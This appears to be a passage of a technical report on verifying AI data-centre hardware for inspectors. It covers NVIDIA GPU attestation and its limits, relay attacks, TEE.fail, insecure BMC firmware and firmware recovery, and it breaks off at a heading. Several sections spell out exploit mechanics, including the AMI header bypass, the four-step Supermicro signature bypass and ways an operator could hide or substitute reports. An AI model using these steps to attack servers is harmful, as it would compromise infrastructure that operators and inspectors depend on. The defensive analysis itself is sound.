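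According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's next generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. The largest training runs use many racks, so an inspector would still have to combine reports from each one.

### What a passing report shows

A passing report shows that a chip with a key certified by NVIDIA signed it after the verifier chose the nonce, and that the chip's measurements matched firmware NVIDIA had listed. This is strong evidence about a particular key, firmware version and moment, but an inspector would usually want to know several other things.

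An attestation report does not show how the GPU behaves afterwards. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". An inspector could request a new report every hour and would notice if the GPU had restarted with different firmware since the last one. But an intruder who exploits a flaw in running firmware may leave the measurements unchanged.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not address a machine's physical location. The same H100 running the same firmware would pass in Virginia or Shenzhen, so location needs a separate check.

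A report also covers only the GPU that signed it. If an operator owns 10,000 GPUs and connects only 9,000 to the inspector's verifier, the inspector receives 9,000 valid reports and nothing about the other 1,000. To discover those, the inspector needs a list of GPUs from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

A match also doesn't mean that the firmware is free of bugs or back doors. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the DICE standard, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. NVIDIA's measurements are especially hard for outsiders to interpret. The forum user asked whether there was a way to reproduce them without querying a GPU, and the reply did not offer one.

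The Trusted Computing Group stresses that the verifier also needs something to grant or withhold. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU runs the customer's programs only after attestation succeeds. An inspector might similarly let a licence lapse or visit the site if attestation fails.

Failed checks become harder to act on as a cluster grows. Suppose an inspector checks 50,000 GPUs every hour, and one check in 100,000 fails for a harmless reason such as a software fault. That is 1.2 million checks and 12 false alarms a day. Visiting the site for each one would soon overwhelm the inspector, but ignoring them would let the operator hide a few real failures among them. The Trusted Computing Group similarly warns that cloud companies might scrap hardware worth millions because of one bad signal.

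### Dependence on NVIDIA

NVIDIA issues the GPU's identity, decides whether to revoke it, and publishes the reference values for the firmware. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of a GPU's certificate. The company hosts the reference values on another public service. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that this second service also covers NVIDIA's network cards and switches.

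This arrangement prevents the operator from controlling the reference values, which is what an inspector wants. It also gives NVIDIA a lot of power over the result. The company could certify a key that belongs to no real GPU, revoke a working GPU's certificate, or publish reference values for firmware with a back door. A government might compel it to do any of these. US inspectors may find that acceptable, but in an agreement between the US and China, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on certificates from an American company. They would probably want additional evidence, for example from GPUs they had the right to take away and examine.

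According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA collects the IP addresses of the verification service's users, along with certificates that uniquely identify their GPUs. Each check could therefore give NVIDIA a rough idea of where a GPU is, although an operator can obscure this by routing its internet traffic through another country.

A cluster with no internet connection cannot reach these services. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the reference values and revocation data on site but is available only by agreement with NVIDIA. Switching to another company's verifier does not remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel offers one that runs locally but still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

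An inspector could depend less on NVIDIA by keeping dated copies of the reference values, and would then notice if NVIDIA changed the values for an existing release. Stored revocation data works less well, because a copy from last month will not list a GPU whose key leaked last week.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published *TEE.fail*, an attack that let them forge attestations from server processors. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot to watch the traffic to and from the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment.

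The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outside intruder would rarely have both, but the operator of a cluster always does. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, so the researchers could not read the data directly. But Intel's encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who has seen how certain values look when encrypted can recognise them later. The researchers watched the processor sign a single attestation and recognised enough of these values to work out the signing key.

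The key they extracted was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the other keys that a processor uses in attestation. They took it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a false report on any computer, even one that had none of the protections the report described. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that this also compromises NVIDIA's confidential computing.

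The attackers took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The false processor attestation made their computer appear to be running a protected virtual machine, and the GPU attestation made it appear to have a protected GPU. The computer passed both checks while running its AI workload with no protection.

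A nonce does not prevent a relay attack, because it shows only that a report is recent. An attacker can forward the verifier's nonce to a real GPU elsewhere, wait for the signed reply, and pass it back. The report is genuine and new, but the researchers' result shows that nothing in the evidence tied the GPU to the computer that presented it.

Relaying could let an operator hide where its GPUs are. A server in a declared data centre could relay responses from GPUs that the operator had moved to another country, and the inspector would see the expected identities with valid signatures. Relaying would not let the operator overstate its number of GPUs, since each has its own identity key and an inspector could spot duplicates.

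### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind out of scope because they expect whoever runs the server to keep it physically secure. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD's processors are vulnerable too, since the researchers extracted a signing key from software inside one of AMD's confidential virtual machines.

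NVIDIA's position before the attack was less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which NVIDIA updated two months earlier, sets the goal that devices inserted on memory connections "cannot leak data or code". It also puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope and leaves protection of the server's memory to the makers of the main processor. An attack that hobbyists can afford does not clearly fit either the goal or the exclusion of sophisticated attacks.

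The GPU's own memory is harder to attack because it sits in the same package as the chip and has no slot where anything could be inserted. Gu and colleagues point out that opening the package to reach the connections carries a high risk of destroying the GPU.

Since TEE.fail, some services that rely on attestation have begun to check that a processor is in a known, secure data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues recommend both. These measures help a customer who trusts the data centre but worries about impostors elsewhere. They help an inspector much less, because the operator of the approved data centre might be the one who inserts the device. Without seals or cameras on the servers, the inspector could not rely on the processor's report.

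### New attacks in 2026

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that the attacker needs control of the motherboard's boot firmware, which configures how data moves inside the processor. Malicious firmware can leave part of that configuration unlocked. The processor's security system then fails to set up its table of memory permissions but reports success.

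Fabricked let the researchers read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, and it worked every time they tried it. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD has released firmware updates for its Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. This makes Fabricked easier to repair than TEE.fail, if verifiers reject machines without the update. Until verifiers do this, an operator could use Fabricked to hide a modified GPU driver, because the processor's report is the only evidence of which driver is running.

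Relay attacks also affect attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encrypted connections used across the web. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client could verify a legitimate server and still end up sending its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

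As of 2026, no public attack appears to have extracted the attestation key of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, so an inspector can put considerable trust in a GPU's signature on its own measurements. It is much riskier to rely on attestation to identify the GPU's server or the driver controlling it. To check either when the operator might cheat, the inspector would probably have to visit the site, pick GPUs at random, and query them through equipment the operator does not control.

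## Switches, network cards and management controllers

An inspector with a valid attestation report from every GPU in a cluster would still know little about its switches, network cards and management controllers, because GPU attestation does not cover them. Switches and network cards carry the data that GPUs exchange during training, and management controllers can restart servers, install firmware and change start-up settings. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, is a good example because NVIDIA has documented how attestation works for many of the rack's other parts.

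### Inside a switch tray

The rack's compute trays hold the GPUs, main processors and network cards. Separate switch trays connect the GPUs to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU link. Each switch tray is a small computer with two NVSwitch chips that carry the traffic, a BMC, programmable logic, and a processor that runs NVOS, a Linux-based operating system.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the sources of evidence in a tray. Five external roots of trust protect the BMC, the main programmable logic chip, the processor's boot firmware and the two NVSwitch chips. Each has its own private key and signs measurements of the component it protects. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) provides a sixth report, which covers the boot loaders for NVOS and some of the boot firmware's settings.

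Each guarded component has two flash chips for its firmware, and the root of trust measures both. It also measures the two areas that hold its own firmware. A malicious image hidden in the inactive copy would therefore change the measurements straight away.

The TPM's evidence covers only the boot loaders and settings. One switch tray in the rack, typically the first, also runs controller software on top of NVOS to manage the NVLink connections. Six passing reports therefore do not show which controller software is running or how it has routed the traffic. Yin and Wang found a similar gap in eight-GPU servers, where a tenant cannot verify the Fabric Manager.

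### What a dishonest collector can hide

The BMC collects reports from the five roots of trust, so an inspector does not normally contact them directly. The inspector's program logs in to the BMC over the management network and requests one component's measurements, supplying a nonce. The BMC passes the request to the right root of trust and makes the signed reply available for download. The TPM's report comes from NVOS over the processor's own network ports, not through the BMC.

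An operator could install altered firmware on the BMC, or place its own program between the BMC and the inspector. Neither the firmware nor the program could change a measurement or reuse last week's report undetected, because the signature covers the measurements and the nonce. A BMC with altered firmware in its flash also could not produce a clean report about itself, because its root of trust is a separate chip with a key that the BMC cannot read.

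A dishonest collector has three better options:

- **Leave a component out.** The BMC supplies the list of components that can attest. If it lists four roots of trust, an inspector who does not know that the tray has five will not miss the other.
- **Report a fault.** Collection runs as a background task, which can fail for innocent reasons.
- **Substitute another tray's report.** As in TEE.fail, the collector can relay the nonce to a genuine device elsewhere, here the same kind of component in a tray with approved firmware, and pass back its reply.

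To catch a substitution, the inspector needs a record of which root of trust belongs in which tray. The BMC reports which component each root of trust protects, but it sends this information separately from the signed measurements, so a compromised BMC could change it.

The inspector also has to supply the nonce every time. NVOS offers another way to request the same five reports, in which the nonce is optional. If the inspector omits it, the BMC generates one, and a compromised BMC could then return an old report along with that report's original nonce.

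Collecting the reports through both the BMC and NVOS would help against an intruder who controls only one of them, but not against the operator, who controls both. The inspector's best rule is to treat a missing report as a failed check until the operator produces the faulty part. This will cause some friction, because hardware in large AI data centres fails often.

### The reports from one rack

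The examples in NVIDIA's GB200 firmware guide (2025) show nine switch trays per rack. Each compute tray has four GPUs, so a rack with 72 GPUs needs 18 compute trays. The guide also shows six external roots of trust in each compute tray, protecting two BMCs, two processors and two programmable logic chips. Each compute tray has four ConnectX-7 network cards and two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processors. Each BlueField card produces two reports, one for the card and one for its BMC.

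| Source of report | Reports per tray | Trays | Reports per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| External roots of trust in compute trays | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| ConnectX-7 cards | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| BlueField-3 cards | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| External roots of trust in switch trays | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| TPMs in switch trays | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | | | **378** |

The GPUs account for fewer than one in five of these reports. A cluster of about 10,000 GPUs would have 139 racks and produce 52,542 reports each time an inspector checked it. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a compute tray in the newer GB300 rack has only one BlueField card, so that rack would produce 36 fewer reports if everything else stayed the same.

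Some parts run firmware but produce no signed report. NVIDIA's guide lists five small programmable logic chips in each compute tray and four in each switch tray, or 126 in a rack, and lists no root of trust for any of them. It also lists none for the switch trays' solid-state drives or for the power shelves. An inspector can read version numbers for most of these parts, but has to trust the management software that reports them. For the switch trays' transceivers, which send and receive signals over cables, NVIDIA's tools show the version as "N/A".

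### Cards, switches and retimers

The rest of the network varies considerably in what an inspector can check.

| Part | What its firmware controls | Check at start-up | Signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSwitch in a GB200 rack | Traffic between the rack's GPUs | By an external root of trust | Yes |
| ConnectX network card | Traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster | By a root of trust in the card | Yes, from ConnectX-7 onwards |
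| BlueField-3 | The same traffic, plus storage and security tasks | By internal and external roots of trust | Yes, two |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet switch | Traffic between racks | Depends on the model | None documented for NVIDIA's switch chips |
| Retimer | The quality and stability of a link | Depends on the maker | Uncommon |

A ConnectX-7 report has separate measurements for the card's fuses and hardware settings, the first changeable code it runs, and the boot code that follows. *ConnectX-7 Measurements* shows that NVIDIA publishes reference values for the code but not for the fuses and hardware settings. *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that NVIDIA leaves out measurements that do not affect a device's security. That is unlikely to be the reason here, because fuses often hold key hashes and minimum versions. Perhaps the settings differ too much between customers for a single reference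 value. An inspector could still record the measurement of the fuses and settings on a first visit and ask for an explanation if it changed.

ConnectX-8 reports also cover the card's security controller and the configuration the server maker chose, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*. This is useful because a card's behaviour, like a GPU's, depends on its settings as well as its firmware.

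BlueField-3, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit, needs closer attention because cloud companies use it to take networking, storage and security work off the main processor. Its internal root of trust holds measurements for the processor cores and the network hardware, while an external one covers its BMC. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* says that customers can install their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's. An inspector might use this to mark cards it has examined and recognise them later without relying entirely on NVIDIA.

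NVIDIA disclosed several serious flaws in these cards in July 2026, including two in the command interface of ConnectX and BlueField cards. A cloud company can divide one card among several tenants, giving each a "virtual function" that acts like a separate card. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes how a tenant with a virtual function could run code on the card and rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) lists the firmware versions affected by the other, nearly identical flaw.

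Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* describes another flaw NVIDIA disclosed that month, also with a severity of 9.0, that let a virtual machine user write to a BlueField-3's memory. NVIDIA found it internally and released fixes, and nobody had reported an attack at the time. These flaws mainly threaten an honest cloud company, whose tenants could use them to take over shared equipment. An operator that wants to deceive an inspector already has easier ways to control its own cards.

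Fixes can come from more than one company. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) supplies corrected ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 firmware for an earlier flaw, but refers owners of affected BlueField cards to NVIDIA. An operator who installs every update from Dell could still have a vulnerable BlueField card.

#### Between the racks

Large training runs use many racks, which exchange data through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. An attacker who controls one of these switches can copy, misroute or drop the traffic passing through it. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the devices that can attest through SPDM. The list includes the newest NVLink switch chip, three generations of ConnectX, BlueField-3 and the external roots of trust, but no InfiniBand or Ethernet switch chip. A switch with external roots of trust could still attest some of its firmware,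 as the GB200 switch tray does, so a buyer would have to ask about each model.

The switches' operating systems need checking too. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports security updates for NVOS on InfiniBand switches and for Cumulus Linux, which runs on Ethernet switches. One of the Cumulus flaws was in the code that handles LLDP, the protocol network devices use to identify themselves to their neighbours. An attacker could exploit the flaw to run code on the switch.

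Retimers are much simpler devices that clean up a signal partway along a link and otherwise leave the traffic alone, so they are easy to overlook. Chhodavdia, who works for the retimer maker Astera Labs, warns in *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On* that their firmware and configuration can still make links unstable or unavailable, and that one system may contain many of them. He recommends signing configuration files and recovery images as well as the main firmware, since an attacker who cannot replace the firmware might be able to change a setting that controls it.

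Chhodavdia regards attestation as more valuable for switches than for retimers, because switches control routing and have more firmware. That priority also seems sensible for an inspector, because an operator could disrupt its own links by altering a retimer but would gain little from doing so.

### How attackers got into AMI's controllers

AMI, whose test keys caused PKfail, also sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to many server makers. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker become an administrator without a password.

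The flaw was in how MegaRAC decided where a request came from. It can accept requests without a password if they come from the server that the BMC manages. To recognise these requests, it checked an address in a header, which is a line of text sent with the request. The BMC's web server added this header automatically, but if the sender had already included one, the web server put the sender's text in front of its own. MegaRAC read only the text before the first colon, so an attacker could pass the check by sending a header that contained the internal address MegaRAC expected, followed by a colon.

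Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* shows how researchers used the flaw to create an administrator account on HPE's Cray XD670, a server with eight GPUs. They also confirmed the flaw in servers from Asus and ASRockRack, and estimated that it affected more than a dozen manufacturers that are AMI customers. About 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs were reachable from the public internet. An attacker could install altered firmware on them, damage the hardware by raising its voltage, or keep the servers restarting indefinitely.

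In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw. On 25 June CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the affected products. Neither CISA nor Eclypsium has named the attackers or their victims.

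AMI sent its fix to the server makers, who then had to build it into their own firmware. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), from late April, lists a separate fixed version for each of four groups of boards. Operators then had to take servers out of service to install the new firmware. Fixes have been available for well over a year, but an inspector in late 2026 would still have to check each server's firmware version.

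NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that its researchers found in AMI's BMC firmware and nine working exploits that they wrote. From a compromised BMC, they used its remote keyboard and screen to change the server's boot settings and take control of the operating system without a password. They also turned off secure boot by writing to the server's flash memory through the BMC. This required no forged signature because they changed a stored setting, not the boot firmware. AMI has since patched the flaws.

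### Supermicro's incomplete fixes

Supermicro's BMCs checked signatures on firmware updates, but an attacker could choose which parts of the file the check covered. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) traces the problem to a flaw that Supermicro first patched in January 2025. Ivanov works for Binarly, the firm that discovered PKfail.

A Supermicro update contains several regions, including a bootloader, a kernel and a file system. A table in the same file lists where each region starts and whether the signature covers it. To check the update, the BMC hashed the listed regions and compared the result with the signature. An attacker could get around this in four steps:

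1. Copy the genuine file system into an unused part of the file.
2. Put a malicious file system in its original place.
3. Add a new table that gives the copy's location, and place it ahead of the genuine table.
4. Upload the file through the BMC's normal update page.

The BMC used the first table it found. It hashed the genuine copy, which matched the signature, and then installed the whole file. At the next start, it ran the malicious version from the usual location.

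Supermicro's first fix limited where the table could place regions. Binarly bypassed that limit by replacing the bootloader and moving the signed material to one of the permitted locations. The second fix required the table to be at a fixed location and to appear in its own list, but it removed the earlier restrictions. Binarly met the new requirement with a region one byte long.

Newer Supermicro boards used a different version of the check with the same weakness. On the X13SEM-F, Binarly changed 512 bytes of the kernel and still passed the check. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that the altered kernel ran even with the board's root-of-trust feature on. This is a serious failure because a root of trust should catch such a change even if the update check misses it.

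Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026, in version 01.08.08 for the X12STW-F board and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F. Ivanov tested them and found that they block these attacks and stop anyone installing the older, vulnerable versions. But Supermicro still signs with the same keys, and the new check on the X13SEM-F runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might disable it. No fourth bypass appears to have become public by early December 2026.

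Ivanov reports no attacks that used these flaws, though Binarly has published working examples of the last two. An outside attacker would first need administrator access to the BMC. Operators of affected servers already have that access, so they could have used these flaws to run altered firmware that the BMC accepted as genuine. An inspector should therefore be cautious about evidence that passed through a Supermicro BMC before the January fixes.

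### NVIDIA's two-controller servers

NVIDIA's DGX and HGX servers have a second management controller, the HMC, on the GPU tray. It updates the firmware of the GPUs and several other parts. Separating it from the main BMC should limit the damage if an attacker takes over the BMC, but that separation has failed in at least two generations.

In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported that NVIDIA had fixed a flaw in its eight-GPU Hopper systems. The flaw let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain administrator access to the HMC. That September NVIDIA disclosed a flaw with the same effect in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. GCVE (2025) lists the affected releases, including GB200 version 1.2. An unofficial copy of NVIDIA's bulletin, *CVE-2025-23337*, lists 1.3 as the fixed version for GB200.

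No public attack appears to use either flaw. An outside attacker who combined them with a flaw like AMI's could get from a BMC's web page to the HMC, which manages the GPUs. The GPUs would still reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature, but the attacker could disrupt them or tamper with the information the HMC passes on about them.

Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) describes a flaw in a microcontroller for the B300's ConnectX-8 cards that could let a remote user disrupt service. It rates the flaw as low severity and notes that a patch is available.

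Some of the exposure comes from unchanged default passwords. NVIDIA's GB200 guide lists the defaults for the switch trays' BMCs and for NVOS. If an operator doesn't change them, anyone on the management network can log in without exploiting a flaw.

### From single reports to a whole cluster

Suppose an inspector wants to establish that all 139 racks in a cluster run approved firmware. Existing attestation could support a procedure like this:

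1. The inspector obtains a list of the parts delivered to the site, with their certificates, from the manufacturers.
2. The inspector's program sends a different nonce to every part, all within a few minutes. The operator then cannot load approved firmware on one rack at a time, just ahead of the check.
3. The program compares the reports with the reference values and with the list of parts.
4. The operator accounts for each missing or failed part, by producing it if necessary.
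5. The inspector visits the site, picks parts at random and queries them directly, to check that each one matches a report from the earlier round.

An inspector can check a random sample of parts during the visit instead of every part. If 1 per cent of the parts in the building had no matching report, checking 300 at random would give the inspector about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. The result would apply only to parts in that building.

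An operator might not want to hand over 52,542 reports that describe its whole network. It could combine their hashes in a tree, like the one in a public signing log, and give the inspector only the top hash. This would commit the operator to one set of reports before it knew which ones the inspector would ask to see. To prove that a report was in the set, it would need to supply only 16 more hashes. The inspector would learn less about the cluster but would have to rely on sampling to find bad reports.

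The harder problem is that each report describes one device in isolation. The attestation specification from the Open Compute Project (2023) sets requirements for the components of a platform, and no published scheme appears to extend this to a whole cluster. In particular, nothing ties together:

- **The parts of one tray.** A switch tray's TPM and its five roots of trust use separate keys, and their reports do not identify one another. The operator could combine reports from two trays and present them as one.
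- **The parts and their connections.** The reports do not show which GPUs were connected to which switches, or how the switches routed their traffic.
- **The reports and the total.** No device signs a statement of how many devices the cluster contains.

Manufacturers could address part of this by having each device sign the identities of its neighbours. A GPU already exchanges data directly with the NVSwitch chips in its rack, so each could include the other's certificate in its signed report. The inspector could then use these reports to map the rack and compare it with the delivery list. A GPU that the operator had moved elsewhere would no longer have the right neighbours.

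This would require new firmware from NVIDIA, and it would work best inside a rack, where every NVSwitch already has a root of trust. Extending the map across racks would also require the InfiniBand or Ethernet switches between them to sign reports.

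## Firmware updates and recovery after corruption

These checks can find bad firmware, but the operator still has to replace it. If devices only refused to run altered firmware, an attacker could disable a whole cluster by corrupting a small file on every GPU. The Open Compute Project's secure boot specification requires that a failed check never leave a device unrecoverable, and that every recovery route also verify signatures. Without the second rule, an attacker could corrupt a device to force it to use a less secure recovery route.

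### From detection to restart

Recovery usually takes six steps:

1. **Detect the problem.** A signature check fails, or a watchdog runs out. A watchdog is a timer that working firmware keeps resetting, so it reaches zero only if the firmware has hung.
2. **Select a trusted image**, from the device's own storage or from outside.
3. **Check the image's signature and version.**
4. **Write it** to flash memory, or stream it straight into the device's working memory.
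5. **Restart** the device.
6. **Confirm** that the new firmware is running, ideally through attestation.

Some devices check the image only after receiving it, which is safe as long as they don't run it before the check. Universal Scalable Firmware's *Security*, part of a specification for platform firmware, adds that a machine with no watchdog should prompt its user to start recovery manually.

The Open Compute Project says a device that finds no valid image should keep trying every permitted source instead of halting. It should also record each failure in a tamper-evident log. After a suspicious failure, it may wait a long and varying time before restarting, which makes the restart harder for an attacker to time.

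### Where the good image comes from

| Source | Works when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second flash copy | The main copy is corrupt, even with no network | The same attacker or fault may have ruined both copies |
| BMC | Both flash copies are corrupt | The BMC has to be working, and an intruder may control it |
| Network | The server has no usable local image | The device needs working network code before it has recovered |

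Restoring from a second flash copy is the fastest way to recover, and Microchip's *Recovery from the Latest Firmware Version* describes an economical way to provide one. A device already needs spare flash to hold a new image while checking it, so it can keep the image there afterwards and block writes to it until the next authorised update. The backup then matches the main copy, including any bugs. An older backup avoids new bugs but may have known security flaws.

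If both firmware copies in a device's flash are unusable, the BMC can send it a recovery image, but a compromised BMC could withhold the image or send an old one.

Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery* argues against relying on network recovery for Chromebook laptops. The recovery code has to be correct when the product ships, because nobody can update it in the field, and users would discover a fault only when they needed the code to repair their computer. The objection is weaker in a data centre, which has wired networks and staff who can test recovery in advance. A management server can also send a firmware image to the BMC, which passes it to the device, so the damaged device needs no network code of its own.

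### The OCP recovery protocol, step by step

The Open Compute Project's Secure Firmware Recovery protocol standardises how a device receives a replacement image. CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* describes hardware that implements a draft of version 1.1. The BMC usually supplies the image, over a simple bus on the circuit board called I3C:

1. The device lists its recovery capabilities in registers that the BMC can read. It sets its status to "recovery mode" and reports that it is awaiting an image, along with the number of the image it needs.
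2. The BMC reads the device's identity, so that it can choose the right file, and confirms the status.
3. The BMC clears the device's receiving buffer and states the size of the image.
4. The BMC sends the image in pieces. If the buffer is full, the device refuses the next piece until it has made room.
5. When the device has the whole image, it changes its status to "recovery pending" and waits.
6. The BMC sends a command to activate the image, and the device verifies it cryptographically.
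7. If the device needs another image, it goes back to the first step and requests it. After the last one, it reports that it is healthy. If any image fails, it reports an error and the BMC abandons the recovery.

Each transfer ends with a one-byte checksum, and the device discards any transfer whose checksum is wrong. The checksum catches most transmission errors but does not stop an attacker, who can compute a correct one for altered data because the calculation involves no secret. Only the cryptographic check in the sixth step blocks malicious firmware.

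*Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) lists the protocol's error codes. One means that the image failed authentication, and another means that the device could not enter recovery mode, perhaps because an administrator had disabled it. An operator should treat the first as a possible attack and the second as a setting to correct before an emergency.

A BMC may be unable to recover a device even if the device supports the protocol. According to Antmicro's *Recovery flow*, a device must support recovery from either an image sent from outside or one stored locally. A device with only the local option could not recover if its flash chip failed, so a buyer should ask which option it supports.

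#### A small image first, then the rest

*Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025), a proposal for the open-source BMC system OpenBMC, explains that GPUs, processors and network cards can reach a state in which ordinary updates no longer work. Many devices then recover in two stages. The BMC first uses the OCP protocol to send a small initial image. Once that image is running, the device can receive its complete firmware through PLDM, the standard that data centres already use for routine updates. Some manufacturers have their own recovery protocols, a few of which send everything in one stage.

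Splitting recovery into two stages keeps the permanent code simple. The chip's fixed hardware and ROM need to handle only a slow, basic bus, while the first image contains the code for faster connections. If that code has a bug, the manufacturer can fix it with a new image, which it could not do for code in ROM.

The basic bus would be far too slow to carry all the firmware. According to Sampath, SMBus, an older alternative to I3C, runs at 400 kilobits per second or less in data centres. At 400 kilobits per second, a first image of 200 kilobytes would take about 4 seconds, but if the rest of the firmware were 64 megabytes, it would take about 21 minutes. USB 2.0, at its full 480 megabits per second, would transfer those 64 megabytes in little more than a second, even with the 15 per cent that Sampath estimates for the update protocol's overhead. Real transfers would be slower, but USB would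 still be much faster than SMBus.

### Streaming boot

A device that can receive its firmware from outside after a failure can also receive it at every start, and then it needs no firmware in its own flash memory. This is called streaming boot, or flashless boot.

Sampath gives several reasons for wanting firmware recovery in very large data centres. Malicious code can survive in flash after an attack, a failed update can leave a device out of service, and flash chips wear out and are usually hard to replace. Writing to flash also takes orders of magnitude longer than reading from it, which complicates updates.

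In Sampath's design, a root of trust for the whole server sends each device a small first image through the OCP protocol and the rest through PLDM, then requests an attestation from the device and checks it. If an intruder altered a device's firmware in memory, the change would disappear when the power went off.

The design creates some new problems:

- **Start-up deadlines.** The PCIe standard for connections inside a server gives a device one second after a reset to answer the main processor. Loading the first image can take four, so the server has to delay those connections until the device is ready.
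- **Resets by tenants.** A cloud customer can often reset a device. If every reset required new firmware, a malicious customer could overload the root of trust, so the device has to keep its firmware through everything except a loss of power.
- **Dependence on one component.** A single root of trust supplies many devices, which may have to wait their turn. If it fails, none of them can start.

Caliptra uses the recovery interface this way in subsystem mode. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the manifest and the control processor's firmware arrive through this interface whenever the chip starts from power-off. The operator would therefore soon notice if the interface stopped working, which largely answers the Chromium designers' objection.

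A chip with Caliptra may still have flash. CHIPS Alliance's *AXI driven Caliptra recovery flow* shows the control processor feeding the same interface from a local flash chip instead of from a BMC. Even with full streaming, the server has to store the images somewhere, and an attacker could target that storage. But the operator then has only one store to protect in each server instead of dozens.

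A warm reset leaves the power on, and Caliptra and the control processor do not reload their firmware. An operator who suspects that an intruder has altered code in memory should therefore cut the power. For routine updates, Caliptra has a "hitless" method, which copies new firmware from a staging area and restarts only the control processor.

### Updating a DGX B200

NVIDIA's current servers still rely on flash, and updating one takes careful sequencing. NVIDIA (2025) gives this order for a DGX B200:

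1. Stop all work on the GPUs and compare the installed versions with the new ones.
2. Update the BMC and restart it.
3. Update the rest of the motherboard tray, including the BIOS, power supplies and PCIe switches.
4. Install a transitional release on the GPU tray, confirm that background copying has finished, and power-cycle the server.
5. Install the latest release on the GPU tray, power-cycle again, and check the versions.
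6. Start background copying for the BMC and the BIOS. When both have finished, unplug every power supply and reconnect them.
7. Update the network cards and storage drives.

Background copying presumably updates the second flash copy to the same version as the first. If an administrator skipped it, the server would run normally on the new firmware but could fall back to the old version after a failure.

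The transitional release is necessary because NVIDIA changed the format of some data in the GPUs' boot firmware. A direct update from a version before the change to one after it can fail verification, even though both versions are genuine. This could also complicate recovery, because an operator who restores an image from before the change may have to install the transitional release before the current one.

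Administrators cannot update one GPU on its own. They have to update the whole GPU tray, including its eight GPUs, switches and security chips. Updates are also used to repair firmware, and NVIDIA warns that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable.

Some of the server's messages are misleading. After a network card update, the software recommends a reboot, but recent ConnectX-7 firmware takes effect only after the administrator disconnects the power. During start-up, the BMC can occasionally report the wrong version for the GPU tray. The BMC usually responds within three minutes of regaining power but can take about ten. An inspector should wait until start-up has finished before treating an unexpected version or an unresponsive BMC as suspicious.

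### Updating a GB200 rack

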